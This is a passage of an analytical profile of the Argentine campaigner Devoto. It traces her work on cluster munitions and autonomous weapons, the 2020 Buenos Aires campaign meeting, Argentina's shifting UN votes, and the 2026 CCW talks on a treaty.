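The 2026 edition of the coalition's main report, the annual *Cluster Munition Monitor*, counted at least 1,063 people killed or injured in 2025, up from 314 in 2024. Ukraine accounted for 927 of them. The count depends heavily on what local authorities report, but the rise is too large for better reporting alone to explain. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) says there has been no confirmed use by any member since governments adopted the treaty in 2008. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, which are not members, used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

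None of that use was in Latin America. Of the 33 Latin American and Caribbean states, 24 are now members. Haiti and Jamaica have signed but not ratified, and Argentina, the Bahamas, Barbados, Brazil, Dominica, Suriname and Venezuela have done neither. Central America has become the world's first zone free of cluster munitions, but the larger zone that Peru proposed in 2007 is still incomplete.

UN News (2025) reports that Argentina is the only former producer of cluster munitions that has not joined the convention. Brazil, by contrast, is still one of 18 countries that make the weapons or reserve the right to do so, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). It was not among the nine countries where the Monitor's researchers found evidence of new production.

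Argentina could therefore join without destroying any cluster munitions. Brazil would have to give up the right to produce them and destroy any stocks it still holds, so it is harder to bring into a regional zone.

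## The move to autonomous weapons

Devoto heard early in her career about autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". She says in *Maria Pia*, an undated Stop Killer Robots profile probably from the early 2020s, that she "didn't understand the issue and the implications" until she became more involved in the campaign against them. She also says there that she studied political science, international relations and economics.

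Devoto does not say what year she became more closely involved. The campaign began in 2013, and several of its first members had worked to ban landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. SEHLAC does not seem to have been among the nine groups on the original steering committee. It had a seat by October 2018, represented by the Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines (Stop Killer Robots, *Steering Committee members*, 2018). Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign at the time, also chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition. SEHLAC was still on the committee in September 2023, when Stop Killer Robots (2023) advertised for more members.

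Devoto probably came to autonomous weapons through people she already knew from the cluster munitions campaign. She does not describe the route herself, but Wanda Muñoz, another SEHLAC member, made the same move through the network.

### The Buenos Aires meeting

Devoto's earliest clearly documented work on the subject dates from the campaign's second global meeting, which APP hosted in Buenos Aires on 26–28 February 2020. More than 80 campaigners from 35 countries attended. Argentina's science ministry provided a science museum as the venue for two of the three days. Devoto shared the opening press conference with Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997 for her campaign against landmines, and Laura Nolan, a programmer who had resigned from Google because she distrusted the purpose of an AI project. That evening the campaigners posed for photographs with a robot called Maria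 in the Plaza de Mayo, the city's main protest square.

During the week a small delegation met the defence minister, Agustín Rossi, the vice foreign minister, Pablo Tettamanti, and two senators responsible for foreign relations, Jorge Taiana and Dalmacio Mera. At the press conference, the speakers had asked Argentina's newly elected government and others in the region to help launch negotiations on a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The Senate issued a proclamation welcoming the meeting, a courtesy that did not commit the government to anything.

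According to Notife's *Buenos Aires* (2020), which carries an interview by the news agency Télam, Argentina was one of 30 countries that had already called for a ban in the CCW talks. The campaigners, who also wanted a ban, hoped Argentina would take a leading role.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots thanked Devoto as leader of the local team, but credited a colleague, Gastón Lacorte, with the political meetings. It did not name the members of the delegation. The event's success is good evidence of her ability as an organiser, but it is unclear how much she helped to get access to ministers.

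### Her case against autonomous weapons

Devoto made her fullest public argument in the Télam interview, where she said it was "completely unacceptable" to let a machine decide to kill. Her moral objection is to who decides, so evidence that a machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier does not answer it. A critic can reply that a ban would be wrong if it led to more civilian deaths, and that the victims have little reason to care who made the decision.

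Devoto also argued that robot soldiers would have no compassion and no ability to analyse a complex, changing situation. She was answering the point that they would not feel hunger, tiredness or pain. Her argument about compassion is weaker than it looks, because soldiers also kill out of fear or revenge, which machines do not feel. Her argument about judgement depends on the state of the technology, and AI has improved so much since 2020 that a treaty based on this argument alone could soon look outdated. But judgement is unusually hard in war, because the enemy is trying to deceive the weapon.

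Vanina Martínez, a computer scientist at Conicet, Argentina's national research council, told Télam the danger was that attackers could hack the software or that programmers' errors would carry over into the weapon. She dismissed the idea of machines that become conscious and pursue their own goals.

The Notife article also lists a lower threshold for going to war, a new arms race and a gap in responsibility. The gap arises because a court may be unable to convict anyone if a weapon kills the wrong person and neither its programmer nor the commander who used it intended or foresaw the attack.

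One argument in the article comes from an open letter that scientists launched in Buenos Aires in 2015. They warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no costly or rare materials, and that it would be only a matter of time before they reached the black market. Devoto's earlier work on small arms dealt with a similar problem of diversion, in which weapons pass from legal to illegal hands, but autonomous weapons are harder to control because software is much easier to copy than a rifle.

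### How much autonomy she would accept

Devoto told Télam that she accepted some autonomy in weapons as long as people kept "meaningful human control" over the critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. Campaigners use "meaningful human control" to mean that a person must understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. She would therefore accept a drone that steers itself if a person decided what it attacked.

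According to the interview, the campaign regarded a fixed South Korean robot that could identify, track and fire at intruders as a forerunner of autonomous weapons. It did not class as autonomous the American drone that had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani the month before the interview, because a person had operated it from thousands of kilometres away. Neither the operator's distance from the victim nor the legality of the attack affected this classification.

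In 2023 Devoto spoke about autonomous weapons to an Argentine newspaper, probably *La Nación*. *Hoy Día* reports her as saying that the user of such a weapon does not choose when or where it will use force and cannot deactivate it. The claim about when and where is largely right. A person switches the weapon on, its sensors compare what they detect with a stored description of a target, and it fires when the two match. The user may choose the area and the hours of operation but does not know exactly whom the weapon will hit, or when.

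The second part is too broad because a designer can include a switch to call off the attack. Such a weapon would still be autonomous by the campaign's definition if no person approved each target. The switch helps only if somebody is watching and has time to use it.

### The military reply

Supporters of military AI say it could spare civilians. An unnamed expert cited by Hoy Día argued that AI can process far more battlefield information than people can, and decide faster and, if the data are good, more accurately. The newspaper also cites a report that predicted more precise weapons and less collateral damage, but acknowledged that the method was not infallible and that such weapons could get out of control. *Inteligencia Artificial y sistemas de armas autónomas letales*, by Villanueva, a retired Argentine colonel, discusses both the benefits and the risks.

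Armies also want autonomous weapons because a drone that can find its own way to a target can keep going after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

Precision in this debate can mean hitting the chosen point or choosing the right target. Software may well hit the chosen point better than a tired pilot, but so can a guided weapon aimed by a person. Devoto doubted that software could choose the right target, and this is where the condition about good data matters most. Armies publish too little about targeting errors, such as a drone hitting the wrong car, for outsiders to settle the question, but even a very good record would not answer her moral objection.

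### Is a preventive ban still possible?

Devoto told Télam that she wanted a preventive ban like the one on blinding lasers. Governments agreed to that ban in 1995, before armies widely used the lasers, because they expected them to cause excessive harm. They agreed to it within the CCW, which requires consensus, so such a forum can ban a weapon early.

The comparison has limits. A laser built to blind people is a device with a single purpose, and armies could give it up without losing much. Autonomy is a capability that engineers can add to a tank, fighter plane or warship, according to the Télam article. An inspector could not see it from the outside.

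The article also said that autonomous weapons did not yet exist, although Martínez said the tools to make them were already available. By July 2024 they were much closer to existing. *Ucrania ve nacer la era de los robots asesinos impulsados por IA* (Mozur and Satariano, 2024) describes a demonstration near Kyiv in which a drone from the Ukrainian company Vyriy used its camera and software to follow a motorcycle. Tracking is only part of the process, and the drone may not meet the campaign's definition of an autonomous weapon if a person selects the motorcycle first.

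Reports from late 2026 differ on how widely autonomous weapons are used. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes growing deployment in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars, "particularly drones". But many military drones have a human pilot, so they do not count as autonomous under the test that excluded the attack on Soleimani. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives a more careful account, citing activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few cases but not rolled out widely.

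On that evidence, it is too late for a strictly preventive ban. Governments could still act before the weapons become common, but the task resembles the campaign against cluster munitions more than the one against blinding lasers, because some armies would have to give up weapons that they or their enemies have begun to use. The landmine and cluster munition treaties show that this can be done, though most of the largest military powers have not joined them.

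### Paraguay and the Belén Communiqué

After the Buenos Aires meeting, Devoto took the campaign to Paraguay, where on 20 September 2022 she spoke on a panel that followed a screening of *Immoral Code*, a short documentary about autonomous weapons. The event's organiser, the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, used her visit to discuss Paraguay's position with the interior and foreign ministries and members of the legislature, according to the group's *Killer Robots*.

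TEDIC also says that Paraguay, though it has no such arms industry, should care because it already uses automated surveillance and control systems and so might one day buy autonomous weapons. TEDIC does not report what the officials answered. In November it presented a panel on gender and bias at a meeting of MERCOSUR countries on autonomous weapons in Montevideo, but its account of the meeting does not mention Devoto.

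In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean governments on autonomous weapons. In the resulting Belén Communiqué, some 33 states, practically the whole region and almost certainly including Argentina, called for the urgent negotiation of a binding international treaty. Three years earlier, by Télam's count, only 30 countries worldwide had called for a ban.

It is unclear whether Devoto attended the conference. She was SEHLAC's coordinator that year and had been making the same request since at least 2020, so she had reason to follow it closely. Costa Rica's diplomats led the work, and there is no sign that she contributed to the text.

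### Argentina changes course

In 2023 Argentina still supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, and it joined a group of mostly Latin American states that submitted a draft protocol to the CCW's experts. Javier Milei became president that December, and the country has since become much less supportive.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists Argentina among the abstentions, alongside China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Nicaragua was the only other country in Latin America or the Caribbean to abstain, and no country in the region voted against. Twelve of the region's governments, including Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, had co-sponsored the text.

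Argentina declined to support the resolution, although the text only called on CCW members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), written after the earlier committee vote, expresses disappointment that the text did not reflect most countries' wish to start negotiations urgently.

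Its other votes that day suggest a general change in foreign policy more than a particular view of these weapons:

| Subject of the resolution | Result (for–against–abstaining) | Argentina's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Abstained |
| AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | Abstained |
| Human control of nuclear command systems that use AI | 118–9–44 | Against |
| A zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East | 173–3–3 | Against |

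Only Israel and the United States joined Argentina in opposing the Middle East zone. Argentina has no nuclear weapons, so a demand for human control over them would not restrict it, and its vote against that demand probably had more to do with its alignment with Washington. The United States voted against all four resolutions, but Argentina did not vote against the one on autonomous weapons.

A few members of Argentina's Congress have taken the opposite view. Margarita Stolbizer, who also sponsored the proposals on cluster munitions, and three co-signatories proposed a declaration of "deep concern" about weapons that can attack targets without any human intervention (Stolbizer, El Sukaria and colleagues, 2022). She later signed a similar draft alone, citing the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, in her reasons for it (Stolbizer, 2024).

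The campaign's arguments had therefore reached at least one legislator, Stolbizer. She may have heard them from Devoto or APP, or found them in the press. Like her proposals on cluster munitions, these declarations would not be binding.

### The Geneva talks in 2026

CCW members had given their group of experts until 2026 to work out the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. At the group's September 2025 session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots. Campaigners by then wanted a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, which fits Devoto's willingness in 2020 to accept some autonomy.

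The experts held their last session in Geneva a year later. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), which carried reporting from the French agency AFP. A shared definition was an advance after years of talks, since governments cannot ban or regulate a weapon until they agree what it is. But the text did not oblige countries to negotiate a treaty.

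That decision fell to the CCW's review conference in November. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and they would probably have won a vote.

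The most detailed account of what happened next comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on conversations in the corridors, but the changes in wording that he reports are specific:

| Stage | What governments would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
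| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold also blames the United States, because its diplomats had helped to weaken the text earlier in the week. The majority made repeated concessions to win the two countries' support. The resulting agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and either country can still block a binding version later.

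Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half full or half empty. The campaigners' disappointment seems more justified. The conference kept the subject under discussion until 2028, but 98 states had wanted more, and nothing it agreed obliges Russia or the United States to accept any limit on these weapons.

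Devoto's most recent known remarks on autonomous weapons are from 2023, and there is no known SEHLAC statement on the November outcome. APP's public work in 2026 has been on ammunition.

Supporters of a treaty can now wait for the CCW or negotiate outside it. Campaigners had already discussed negotiating outside the CCW with diplomats from Argentina and Paraguay at the 2020 meeting in Buenos Aires. They would need a government willing to convene the talks, as Norway did for cluster munitions. Brazil, which still has not joined the cluster munitions treaty, is now a more likely candidate than Argentina. After the conference, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".
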